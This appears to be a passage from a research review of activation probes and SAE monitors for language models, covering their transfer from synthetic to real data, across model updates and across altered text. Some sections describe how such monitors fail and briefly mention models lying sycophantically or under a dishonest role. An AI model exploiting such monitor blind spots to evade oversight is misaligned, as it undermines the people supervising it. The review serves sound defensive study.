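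A monitor can do worse on real data than on synthetic data even when its training set is large and varied. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor for a model by the company Reflection AI on more than a million labelled passages from synthetic and real sessions with AI agents. The monitor is a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from token to token. It caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test set and raised a false alarm in 5.44% of the harmless sessions. It still did worse on sessions from deployment than on synthetic ones, and it detected harmful passages less well as the preceding text grew longer. It flagged only 0.56% of a separate collection of ordinary coding sessions, so a false alarm rate is hard to interpret without a description of the harmless data used to measure it.

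### Personal data at Rakuten

The main field result in favour of SAEs comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to filter names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses out of messages to its AI agents. It did not want to train detectors on customers' messages, to protect their privacy, so Goodfire trained them on synthetic text. It then tested them on real messages in English and Japanese, which varied more in format and length than the synthetic text.

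The probes classified every token using activations from Llama 3.1 8B. Rakuten runs this model as a "sidecar", which processes the same messages as the larger model that answers the user. Goodfire compared these detectors:

- an SAE probe, which applied a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) to the latents
- an activation probe, which applied XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, to the raw activations
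- attention probes on either the latents or the raw activations
- DeBERTa, a smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned to do the task by itself, without Llama's activations.

The SAE probe held up best among the probes when the data changed from synthetic to real. Goodfire called its advantage over the activation probe "particularly striking", but published each detector's recall, the share of personal data it found, only in charts. DeBERTa found as many items as the SAE probe when only exact matches counted, and more when marking half of an item's tokens was enough. The post reports an F1 score of 96% for the SAE probe and 51% for Llama 3.1 8B when it was simply asked to find the personal data.

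Goodfire sells interpretability services, and Rakuten is a customer. Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, a page for prospective customers, lists "best-in-class recall" among the outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with DeBERTa's results. The technical post is more candid, reporting both those results and the team's surprise that the SAE probe beat the activation probe, because laboratory studies had usually found the opposite.

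The difference has several possible causes. Goodfire suggests that the shift from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the shifts in earlier studies. Its SAE had only eight latents per activation dimension, so it may have split concepts into narrow latents less often. The task also concerned single tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of the text was Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support. Language seems to matter, since the SAE probe had no advantage on English-only data from the training distribution.

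The choice of classifier may matter too. A decision tree usually splits the data on one input at a time, which suits latents better than the individual numbers in an activation, since those usually mean little on their own. Goodfire also tried logistic regression and kept whichever classifier worked best for each kind of input. That is a fair way to look for a good product, but it doesn't compare an SAE probe with a linear probe, so it doesn't overturn the laboratory results on those.

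### Reusing a probe on a newer model

Developers often turn one base model into several successors by training it further. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a distilled model trained on reasoning text written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. The prompts came from XSTest, a dataset that uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"

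The probes had AUROCs between 0.878 and 0.931 on the base models, and these changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors. Yet the "safety direction", which points from the average safe activation to the average unsafe one, had rotated by 17° to 35°.

These results are compatible because a probe measures only the part of an activation that lies along its own weights. Suppose the probe is w = (1, 0) and the difference between the two averages is (1, 0) in the base model. If the difference rotates by 30° without changing length, it becomes (0.87, 0.5). The probe now sees a gap of 0.87, or cos 30°, instead of 1. This costs little AUROC. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve with the same spread, then

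AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where d is the gap divided by the spread and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to d = 1.81. Multiplying d by 0.87 lowers the AUROC to 0.87, and a rotation of 35° would lower it to 0.85.

The loss disappears if further training adds a component at right angles to the probe. If the difference becomes (1, 0.58), its direction has also rotated by 30°, but the gap along the probe is still 1. The successors did separate the classes slightly better than their base models. Probes trained on the successors had AUROCs 0.003 to 0.052 higher than the base probes had on the base models.

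Tsatsos also found that the transferred probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation available in the distilled models, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles alone. The margins of error are wide, but the difference could arise if the added component lies in a direction along which prompts vary widely for other reasons, because a new probe would then gain little from using it. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation is not specific to safety.

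Changing the dataset hurt the probes' performance far more than changing the model. On prompts from OR-Bench, which also mixes alarming but harmless requests with toxic ones, the probes' AUROCs on their own base models were only 0.669 to 0.840. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them, although their AUROCs hardly changed.

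XSTest may also be an unusually easy test of whether probes can be reused. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes on two models after LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. This rose to 54% when the model's original weights were also compressed, though compression alone rarely did harm. Across all updates, such drops affected 57% of the probes for personal data but only 8% of those trained on XSTest. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning one model on just 256 examples about refusals lowered the performance of standard probes by 8.1 points.

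Duan tested each probe on the same prompts before and after the update, so the loss in performance cannot be due to a cue missing from the new data. The update must have changed how the model encodes whatever the probe detects. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was still there. Realigning the activations without any labels also repaired every failure in a targeted test. Running the probe on a separate model, as Rakuten does, avoids the problem as long as the company leaves that model unchanged.

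### Useful detectors and the model's own concepts

Field evidence can show that a detector catches enough of what its owner wants to catch without too many false alarms. This doesn't establish that the detector tracks a concept the model uses, because the labels describe the text and not the model's computations. For example, DeepMind's experts judged whether a prompt was an attack, so the error rates measure how well the probe agrees with the experts.

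Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, found that a monitor can work almost as well without access to the computations that produced a model's behaviour. Their monitors predicted whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or an instruction planted in a tool's output. Some used the computations that produced the answer, while others used only the same model's computations on an altered version of the transcript, for instance one with different formatting. Monitors using the original computations did best in every setting, but never by more than 0.014 AUROC over the best alternative. Their advantage was larger for examples where a light paraphrase of the prompt changed the model's behaviour.

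Rakuten's detector uses activations from Llama 3.1 8B, not from the model that answers customers. Its success on real messages is good evidence that Llama 3.1 8B encodes information about personal data, but it is not evidence of whether the answering model has a concept of personal data.

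## Frozen and retrained probes for truth and correctness

When a frozen probe fails on new data, retraining it on that data shows whether the information is still there. If the retrained probe also fails, the first probe's direction can't be the only problem. Truth suits this test because researchers can negate, misspell or translate a statement and usually still know whether it is true.

### Truth directions and negated statements

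In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks to separate true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. But Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that these probes failed on negated versions of the statements they were trained on. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark presented evidence for a linear truth direction that carries over to other topics and sentence structures. In 2025, Waïss Azizian and colleagues reported that truth directions for different tasks are nearly at right angles to each other.

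Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained the failure on negation with two directions instead of one. In their model, a statement's activation is roughly

a = μ + τ·g + τ·p·r

Here μ is an average, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g stands for truth in general, while r reverses its meaning when the statement contains "not". Leaving out μ, suppose g = (1, 0) and r = (0, 2):

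| Statement | Activation | Probe trained on affirmative statements, w = (1, 2) | Pooled probe, w = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The frozen probe is perfect on affirmative statements but has an AUROC of 0 on negated ones. In this example, r records only whether the city and country match, and a match makes an affirmative statement true but a negated one false.

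Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this pattern in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation, and the general truth direction for about 10%. By the middle layers the general direction dominated, and the frozen probes worked on negated statements too. The split into two directions may therefore be a stage in the model's processing, and a probe that fails on negation may just have been trained on too early a layer.

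### Retraining on altered text

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, built a whole study on retraining. They trained over 2,000 probes on ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using statements from four public datasets. They altered the statements in five ways:

- one to five typos
- stray punctuation marks, from one every 25 characters to one every 5
- negation, which reverses the label
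- the word order of Yoda from Star Wars, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- machine translation into French and Spanish.

For each altered version of a dataset, the researchers trained and tested a linear probe and a non-linear probe (a small neural network). They also gave the model six worked examples, asked it whether each statement was correct, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two possible answers.

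They used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar each version was to the model. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

Text has a higher perplexity when a model gives its tokens lower probabilities. If every token gets a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. The researchers checked this measure on OLMo, a family of models with public training data. Versions of the statements with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences that were rarer in those data (correlation −0.69).

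On the unaltered statements in Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. Retraining did not keep the scores at that level on altered text. The researchers fitted a line to AUROC against perplexity, where a more negative slope means that scores fall faster as perplexity rises. The slopes were −0.43 and −0.46 for the two probes and −0.64 for the model's own answers. The main text gives −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the non-linear one, but the appendix reverses them. The table follows the appendix.

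| Model | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |

The slopes are useful only for comparisons. The paper calls them standardised, but one is −5.30, and a slope standardised in the usual way can't be steeper than −1. The flat line for Gemma's linear probe may not be a good sign, because a probe that learned nothing would also produce a flat line.

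The decline was not limited to facts the model didn't know. The researchers repeated the test using only the multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. The non-linear probe started from a higher AUROC on these questions, but its slope was −0.67, compared with −0.53 on the full set. For the model's own answers, the slopes were −0.67 and −0.59. The researchers selected the questions using their original wording, so the model may no longer have known the answers once the wording changed.

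Translation hardly raised perplexity but lowered AUROC more than its perplexity would predict, so unfamiliarity, as measured by perplexity, can't explain every drop. Negation made no difference to either retrained probe, which shows that the information was still in the activations. The failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found therefore came from the probe.

A retrained probe's success on negated statements doesn't show that the model had worked out whether they were true. In the example with Paris, the probe could succeed by reading only whether the city and country match and reversing the sign. A pooled probe could not do this, because a match means "true" in the affirmative half of its training data and "false" in the negated half.

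### Has the model lost the information?

Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge is brittle because their internal representations of truth depend on familiar wording. A retrained probe could also get worse for other reasons.

One is that the altered text itself contains less information. A single typo can turn "Mali is in Africa" into "Bali is in Africa", after which the original label is wrong and no detector should reproduce it. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's score with a floor, which is the best score possible from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, which is the best score possible from the whole input:

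share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. To weight the studies properly, a model had to infer how much their true effects varied. When the data became noisier, the R² of a probe for the studies' total weight fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered about the same share of the range between floor and ceiling, 0.63/0.81 = 0.78 before the change and 0.31/0.38 = 0.82 after it. The lower R² thus reflects less informative data rather than a breakdown in the model's representation.

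Nobody has measured such a ceiling for Haller and colleagues' statements. Heavy typos probably lower it, but Yoda's word order should hardly change it, because people can still understand the reordered sentences. The drop in probe performance on reordered sentences is therefore better evidence of brittle representations than the drop on misspelt ones.

The researchers may also have probed the wrong layer for altered text. For each dataset, they chose the layer that worked best on unaltered text and kept it for the altered versions. A model may need a few more layers to recognise a misspelt name, in which case a probe at the original layer would read the activation too early.

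The results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, suggest that something like this happened. Both retrained probes declined much faster than the model's own answers. Since those answers come from the model's activations, some of the information that the probes missed must have been available when the model answered. However, only the prompts used to get those answers asked for a judgement, and the model may not compute the truth of a statement as fully when it merely reads it.

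Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" and found that the question changed the activations. For simple facts, the truth directions with and without the question were almost at right angles in many layers. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to facts without the question, but its AUROC on facts averaged 0.96 across various versions of the question.

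### Probes for the model's own answers

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied uncertainty probes, which predict whether a model's own answer is right. They also trained over 2,000 probes, but tested them on other datasets instead of altered text. The table shows results for a probe that is a small neural network, applied to a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The metric measures how well the probe identifies the worst answers to reject, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance.

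| Probe's training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training examples | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The first row is effectively the retrained probe, and the others are frozen. Every probe had 1,800 training examples, so the frozen ones were not short of data. For short answers, the probability the model gave its own answer scored 0.57, better than any frozen probe in the table.

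Linear probes also did well when trained and tested on each dataset separately. Stacey and colleagues infer that the activations still carry information about correctness but encode it differently across datasets. That is possible, but probes that had learned a different cue in each dataset would produce the same scores.

At least some of the failure comes from the labels. The researchers mainly labelled answers with an automatic score for agreement with a reference answer. On medical questions from PubMedQA, this score was low for bare "yes" or "no" answers, so a probe could partly predict it from the form of the answer. With these labels, performance on PubMedQA fell from 0.39 to 0.04 when the probe was trained on other datasets, and to 0.19 when those datasets also involved a different task. With a language model's judgements as labels for both training and testing, performance fell from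 0.69 to 0.31 and 0.46 respectively, which are still large drops but proportionally smaller.

Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove such cues from the training data. They added "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained the probe to detect whether the added word was accurate. Half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones got "True", and the rest got "False", so an answer's length or style could not reveal the label.

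The researchers trained probes on trivia questions and tested them on two other datasets, HaluEval and PopQA, in three small models. The new probes beat ordinary correctness probes in five of six comparisons. In Gemma 2 2B, AUROC on HaluEval rose from 0.65 to 0.74, although the new probe was slightly worse on the trivia questions. We would expect this if ordinary probes rely partly on cues in their training data. But the new probes also read a different token, and adding "True" may prompt the model to evaluate the answer, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

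The paper also reports that non-linear probes mostly did better than linear ones, and concludes that a single direction misses part of the signal. The experiment's design makes this conclusion hard to judge. Suppose an activation has one number for whether the answer is correct and another for whether the added word is "True". The word is appropriate when the two numbers match, at (1, 1) and (0, 0), and inappropriate at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both groups average (0.5, 0.5), so no linear probe can separate them, even though correctness is linear. A non-linear probe can compare the two numbers, and its better scores may come from that comparison.

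How well a probe transfers between two datasets can also depend on which one it was trained on. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), a sparse probe trained on biomedical questions had an AUROC of 0.969 on biomedical questions but only 0.626 and 0.646 on two sets of general questions. Probes trained on the general sets scored 0.868 and 0.809 on the biomedical questions. The biomedical probe may have had the highest in-domain score because its dataset contained a cue that the others lacked.

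### Why retraining helped in one study and not the other

The datasets that Stacey and colleagues used contain ordinary questions and articles, which were new to the frozen probes but probably not to the language models. Typos and stray punctuation make a text less familiar to the model, and may also remove some of the text's information. Retraining can fix a probe that learned the wrong direction, but it can't restore information that the model failed to extract or that the text no longer contains.

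The two studies also probed different things. Haller and colleagues' probes judged statements that someone else had written, while uncertainty probes read a model's activations as it produces an answer. If a misspelt question confuses the model, its activations may contain little information about the facts but still indicate that its answer is a guess. Retraining an uncertainty probe on misspelt questions would show how much this difference matters.

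A retrained probe can fail even on clean text, because the task may be too hard. Poulis and colleagues wrote statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A frozen probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on these statements, while a probe retrained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the frozen probe had missed information that was there. For arithmetic with three operations, however, even a probe trained on the same kind of problem reached only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the result was correct. The text was clear in both cases, but the model may not have been able to check the arithmetic.

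### How general are truth directions?

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared frozen, retrained and pooled probes in Llama 3.3 70B to see whether a single direction works for different kinds of truth. They collected true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They added cases of sycophantic lying, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. In another dataset, the model was prompted to pretend to be dishonest.

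Probes trained and tested on the same dataset all had AUROCs above 0.95. Probes for the five basic types also transferred well to one another, but scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. A single probe trained on the pooled data did about as well on every dataset as the separate probes, so the poor transfer did not mean that the encodings were incompatible.

It is less clear that the pooled probe detects truth. In the dataset with the dishonest role, a true statement goes against the prompt, so the researchers labelled it a lie. A perfect detector of literal truth would get all of these labels wrong. A probe that works on this dataset as well as on ordinary statements has to respond to something other than literal truth, perhaps whether a statement is what the prompt calls for.

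The pooled probe may also be a sum of several narrower directions, as in the earlier example of two encodings that differ without conflicting. Ying and colleagues found narrow directions. After removing the directions that worked everywhere and those that several types shared, they could still train probes that were accurate on one type and close to chance on the others. They conclude that general, partly shared and specific truth directions coexist.

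The angle between two probes can be a misleading measure of their similarity. Two probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) look almost opposite, because the cosine of the angle between them is −24/26 = −0.92. But if the second number in the activation never varies, the two probes rank every example identically. Ying and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each direction by how much the test data vary along it. The corrected cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Nearly perpendicular truth directions, such as those Azizian and colleagues found, are therefore weak evidence that a model has separate concepts of truth.

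Low cosines are more worrying when each direction is the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports a cosine of about 0.12 between these directions for different datasets. A probe along one dataset's direction would capture only 12% of an equally large difference in another dataset. If the probe's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both datasets, an AUROC of 0.95 would fall to 0.58.

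The differences between truth directions seem to be more than accidents of training. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared directions for different categories of facts in fourteen models and found a similar arrangement in all of them, with an average agreement of 0.80 after correction for measurement error. The models' input embeddings lacked this arrangement, so it must arise during processing.

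### Truth during a conversation

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a direction in a model's activations can reverse its meaning within a single chat. The researchers trained a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. They then added a short exchange before the questions in which the user declared "opposite day" and the model gave a few wrong answers. With this exchange in the context, the probe scored the false answers higher than the true ones.

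The probe might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. To prevent this, the researchers trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts. They tested it after two longer conversations, one about the model's own consciousness and one about the spiritual power of chakras, in which the model eventually describes itself as a god. The probe still worked on general science questions, but its scores reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation. A probe trained on pooled data handles the kinds of context in that data but can still fail in others.

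The model's answers changed along with the probe's scores:

| Questions | No conversation | After opposite day | After the conversation on the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | – |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

After either of the two longer conversations, the model still answered 95% of the general science questions correctly. On opposite day, it answered most of them incorrectly, but the pooled probe could still identify the right answers, so the activations still distinguished right answers from wrong ones. After the chakra conversation, the model's answers and the probe's scores were both wrong. Either the model now encoded the false claims as true, or the probe had again learned something that usually, but not always, accompanies truth.

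Lampinen and colleagues think the model's encoding depends on the role it is playing. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's scores switched back and forth with the speaker. Science fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a language model that becomes conscious. The request to Max the burglar might therefore change the encoding of harmful intent more than a page from a crime novel would. But the study covered only a few conversations, and the right answers to questions about a model's consciousness are open to dispute.

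### Information the model may not use

A retrained probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. In Haller and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, negation did not hurt the performance of either retrained probe, but it made the model's own true/false answers worse. The activations contained enough information to label the negated statements correctly, but the model's answers did not fully reflect it.

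Ying and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses truth directions by adding them to its activations while it processed factual questions. Most of the specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while the general direction reduced it. The general direction may therefore be useful to a probe without playing any part in how the model answers. But testing on factual questions favours directions fitted to facts, and all the effects were small.

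Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared directions from logistic regression with differences between averages. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression gave the better detector, while the difference between averages influenced the model's behaviour more. For sycophancy, the results were reversed.

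## Comparing detector failures with the model's own errors

If a detector fails because the model's own concept breaks down on unfamiliar text, the model should also do worse on that text at tasks that need the concept, as one commenter in the LessWrong exchange predicted. If the detector has only learned the wrong cue, its failures should be largely unrelated to the model's errors. Testing this requires comparing the detector's failures with the model's errors on the same inputs, and most of the available evidence doesn't include that comparison.

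### Typos, test scores and active latents

Suresh and colleagues put typos into questions from MMLU and left the instructions and worked examples clean. Each affected word had either two swapped letters, a letter from a neighbouring key or wrong capitals. With typos in 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9%, and the reasoning model GPT-5-thinking-nano from 91.3% to 86.5%, although most of its reasoning traces suggested that it had noticed the typo.

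More typos also increased the number of active latents in an SAE on layer 19 of Llama. In the small model that the team had trained on clean children's stories, putting typos in every word raised the number of different latents active in a text by nearly 30%. In their ICML summary, Suresh and colleagues call the extra latents "unnecessary, spurious concepts", which implies that the model itself represents the text incorrectly.

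The two trends fit that interpretation, but they would also appear without it. Suppose typos make a model fail on 20 more questions out of 100 and sharply raise the latent count on 20 questions. The averages are the same whether these are the same 20 questions or two sets with no overlap. The study averages over all questions at each typo rate, so it can't distinguish these cases. The slopes that Haller and colleagues fitted to whole datasets have the same limitation.

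An SAE trained only on clean text might also use more latents even when the model processes the input correctly. Suppose the model recognises "nieghbour" as "neighbour" in an early layer, but its activations keep a trace of the misspelling. The SAE has no latent for that trace, so it uses several unrelated ones to approximate it, which raises the count.

Tokenisation could also inflate the count for Llama. A typo can split a familiar token into several, and more latents can activate over a longer sequence. The small model doesn't have this problem because each of its tokens is a single character and the typos don't change a word's length.

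Some of Llama's loss of accuracy on MMLU may have little to do with concepts, because typos could have stopped it from recognising any questions it had memorised. Suresh and colleagues repeated the test on MMLU-CF, a version designed to exclude such questions. With typos in 75% of the words, Llama's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 46.3%, about half the loss that a 5% typo rate had caused on MMLU. The number of active latents rose by up to 10.2%.

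### The energy score

Suresh and colleagues combined the SAE's two signs of trouble, a poor reconstruction and unusual latents, into an energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖²/s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

The first term is the reconstruction error divided by s, the median error on the SAE's training data. In the second term, pᵢ is the share of training examples on which latent i was active. A latent that was active on half of the examples adds nothing, because log 1 = 0. One that was active on one example in a thousand adds 6.9 times its strength. Latents that were active on more than half of the examples lower the score.

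In the small model, the average score was 527.9 on clean stories and 568.7 when half the words had typos. It was 558.0 on modern poetry and 600.4 on Shakespeare, so the score rises with unfamiliar style as well as with errors. Its AUROC for separating clean stories from stories with typos in 20% of the words was 0.82.

The study also compares the energy score with entropy text by text. Entropy here presumably measures how uncertain the model was about the next token. The correlation was only 0.09 at the 20% typo rate and 0.43 at 80%. Uncertainty is not the same as error, but we would expect a stronger correlation at 20% if light typos disrupted the SAE and the model on the same texts. However, fine-tuning the small model on high-energy texts prepared it better for new typos than fine-tuning on low-energy ones, which suggests that the score partly reflects what the model has yet to learn.

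The jailbreak results are closer to the comparison we need, because they match the SAE's latents to the model's behaviour on each prompt. Llama complied with 4,571 of 9,938 jailbreak prompts. A classifier that used only the number of additional active latents distinguished successful jailbreaks from unsuccessful ones 67.8% of the time. But this classifier doesn't detect harmful intent, and the model may have recognised the harm in prompts it complied with.

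The team then fine-tuned Llama to move its latents on successful jailbreaks towards their average strengths on unsuccessful ones. Compliance on held-out jailbreaks fell from 46% to 7%, with hardly any loss on MMLU and no increase in refusals of harmless requests that look harmful. Suresh and colleagues think the fine-tuning removed concepts that had distracted the model. However, the training target was the model's average state just before a refusal, so the model may simply have learned to refuse this kind of prompt.

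A similar experiment used passages with errors from automatic speech recognition. Fine-tuning raised the share of exactly correct answers from 49.5% to 58.3% on these passages, but also from 60.0% to 67.9% on the clean originals. The gap shrank only from 10.5 to 9.6 points, so most of the improvement didn't come from handling the recognition errors better.

### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

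A model can also fail while a detector finds the right answer in its activations. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave models a list of eight nouns, each paired with an action word. After 64 random tokens, the model had to name the action paired with one of the nouns. The pairs changed in every trial, so the model could not rely on facts from its training.

The researchers trained a linear probe for each model and tested it on new trials that the model got wrong. Across 14 models, the probe identified the right action in 32% of these trials on average, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among the eight actions. The highest accuracy was 65%, for OPT-1.3B. In most models, the probe's answer tended to change correctly when the researchers kept the list and asked about another noun, so the answer didn't depend on the list alone.

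They then tried to repair the errors. Whenever the probe and the model disagreed, they moved the activation from the model's answer towards the probe's answer and let the model continue. They didn't need to know the right answer. In a version of the task with six pairs and more distracting text, this raised the accuracy of all eight models tested, by 16.8 points on average:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct answers kept |
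|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 93% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 86% |

Random changes of the same size repaired far fewer errors. For DeepSeek-Coder, even moving the activation towards the true answer repaired only 18% of errors, so a better probe would not have helped much at that layer.

A model can answer wrongly even when its internal activations distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 logical conclusions were valid. Half were, but the model said yes to all of them. Linear probes distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96. The model's own preference for "yes" over "no" was also stronger for valid conclusions, with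 an AUC of 0.89, but it always answered "yes" because its threshold was off by 4.6 standard deviations. Judged by accuracy alone, the model would have seemed to have no concept of validity.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) traced a counting failure to a single MLP block, which replaced a correct count with a fixed wrong one. The detailed analysis used only one prompt per condition. *RepProbe* (2026) found a similar gap between representations and outputs in models that count repeated actions in videos. For one model, a linear probe on the final layer beat the model's own answer by an average of 1.42 repetitions. The model's output layer is also linear and reads the same activation, so the count was available to that layer in a usable form.

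Despite these cases, probe failures and model errors may often be related. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a trained probe could read the right answer in 27% to 31% of the cases where the model failed, but failed in the rest. A probe trained on random labels could read it in 10% to 15%. Ravulapalli and colleagues' probe barely beat guessing on the model's errors when a later instruction had replaced one of the pairs.

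In other errors, a specific piece of information seems to be missing. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) studied problems in which a model has to recall two numbers and add them. The two numbers were usually about as easy to find in the activations when the model's answer was wrong as when it was right, but their sum appeared 10 to 16 times as often when the answer was right. Some link between the sum and a correct answer is unavoidable, because a model that answers correctly must have formed the sum somewhere. But it's unlikely that the activations were just harder to read on the failed problems, since the two numbers would then have been harder to find too.

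In an older example, *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) used probes to track how an LSTM, a type of language model that predates transformers, represented whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. When the model chose the wrong verb form, the probes could show where this information had become corrupted. Correcting it during difficult sentences greatly improved the model's accuracy, so the probes had found errors that contributed to the model's mistakes.

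### Facts that a model can build on

A detector's failure may also predict which knowledge a model can extend to new cases. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) started with relations that models had already learned, such as which continent a place is in. They gave each answer an arbitrary label, for example "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then fine-tuned a model on sentences from an invented novel, in which the emblem of Italy shows a crab, without explaining the rule. If the model then chose "crab" for Munich, it must have used something it had already learned about Munich.

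Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measured how well a linear probe could read the original answers from the activations for the places. They also measured recall, meaning how often the model itself completed sentences such as "Paris is located in" correctly. They repeated this for 70 relations in eleven models and correlated both measures with the fine-tuned model's accuracy on new cases:

| Measured before fine-tuning | Correlation with accuracy on new cases | After controlling for the other measure |
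|---|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 | 0.40 to 0.58 |

Readability still had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for recall, the number of answers, the number of training examples and how often the names appear in a large text collection.

The errors on individual cases show the same pattern. If a fine-tuned model said "zebra" for Munich, the researchers translated this back into "Asia" and checked whether Asia was among the probe's three highest-ranked answers for Munich. The probe's top three included the fine-tuned model's wrong answer in 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among the cases. The original model's top three included it in 11.5% of errors, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. The probe's mistakes therefore predicted the fine-tuned model's mistakes better than the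 original model's answers did, although they left most of those mistakes unexplained.

This supports a version of the prediction in which a probe's failure is a sign of information that the model can output but can't easily reuse. However, the result may reflect how fine-tuning works more than it reflects the model's ontology. Fine-tuning on a few examples probably favours distinctions that are prominent in the activations. The probe does too, because it uses only the 16 directions along which the activations vary most. The new cases were also ordinary names, so the experiment doesn't show what happens on unusual text.

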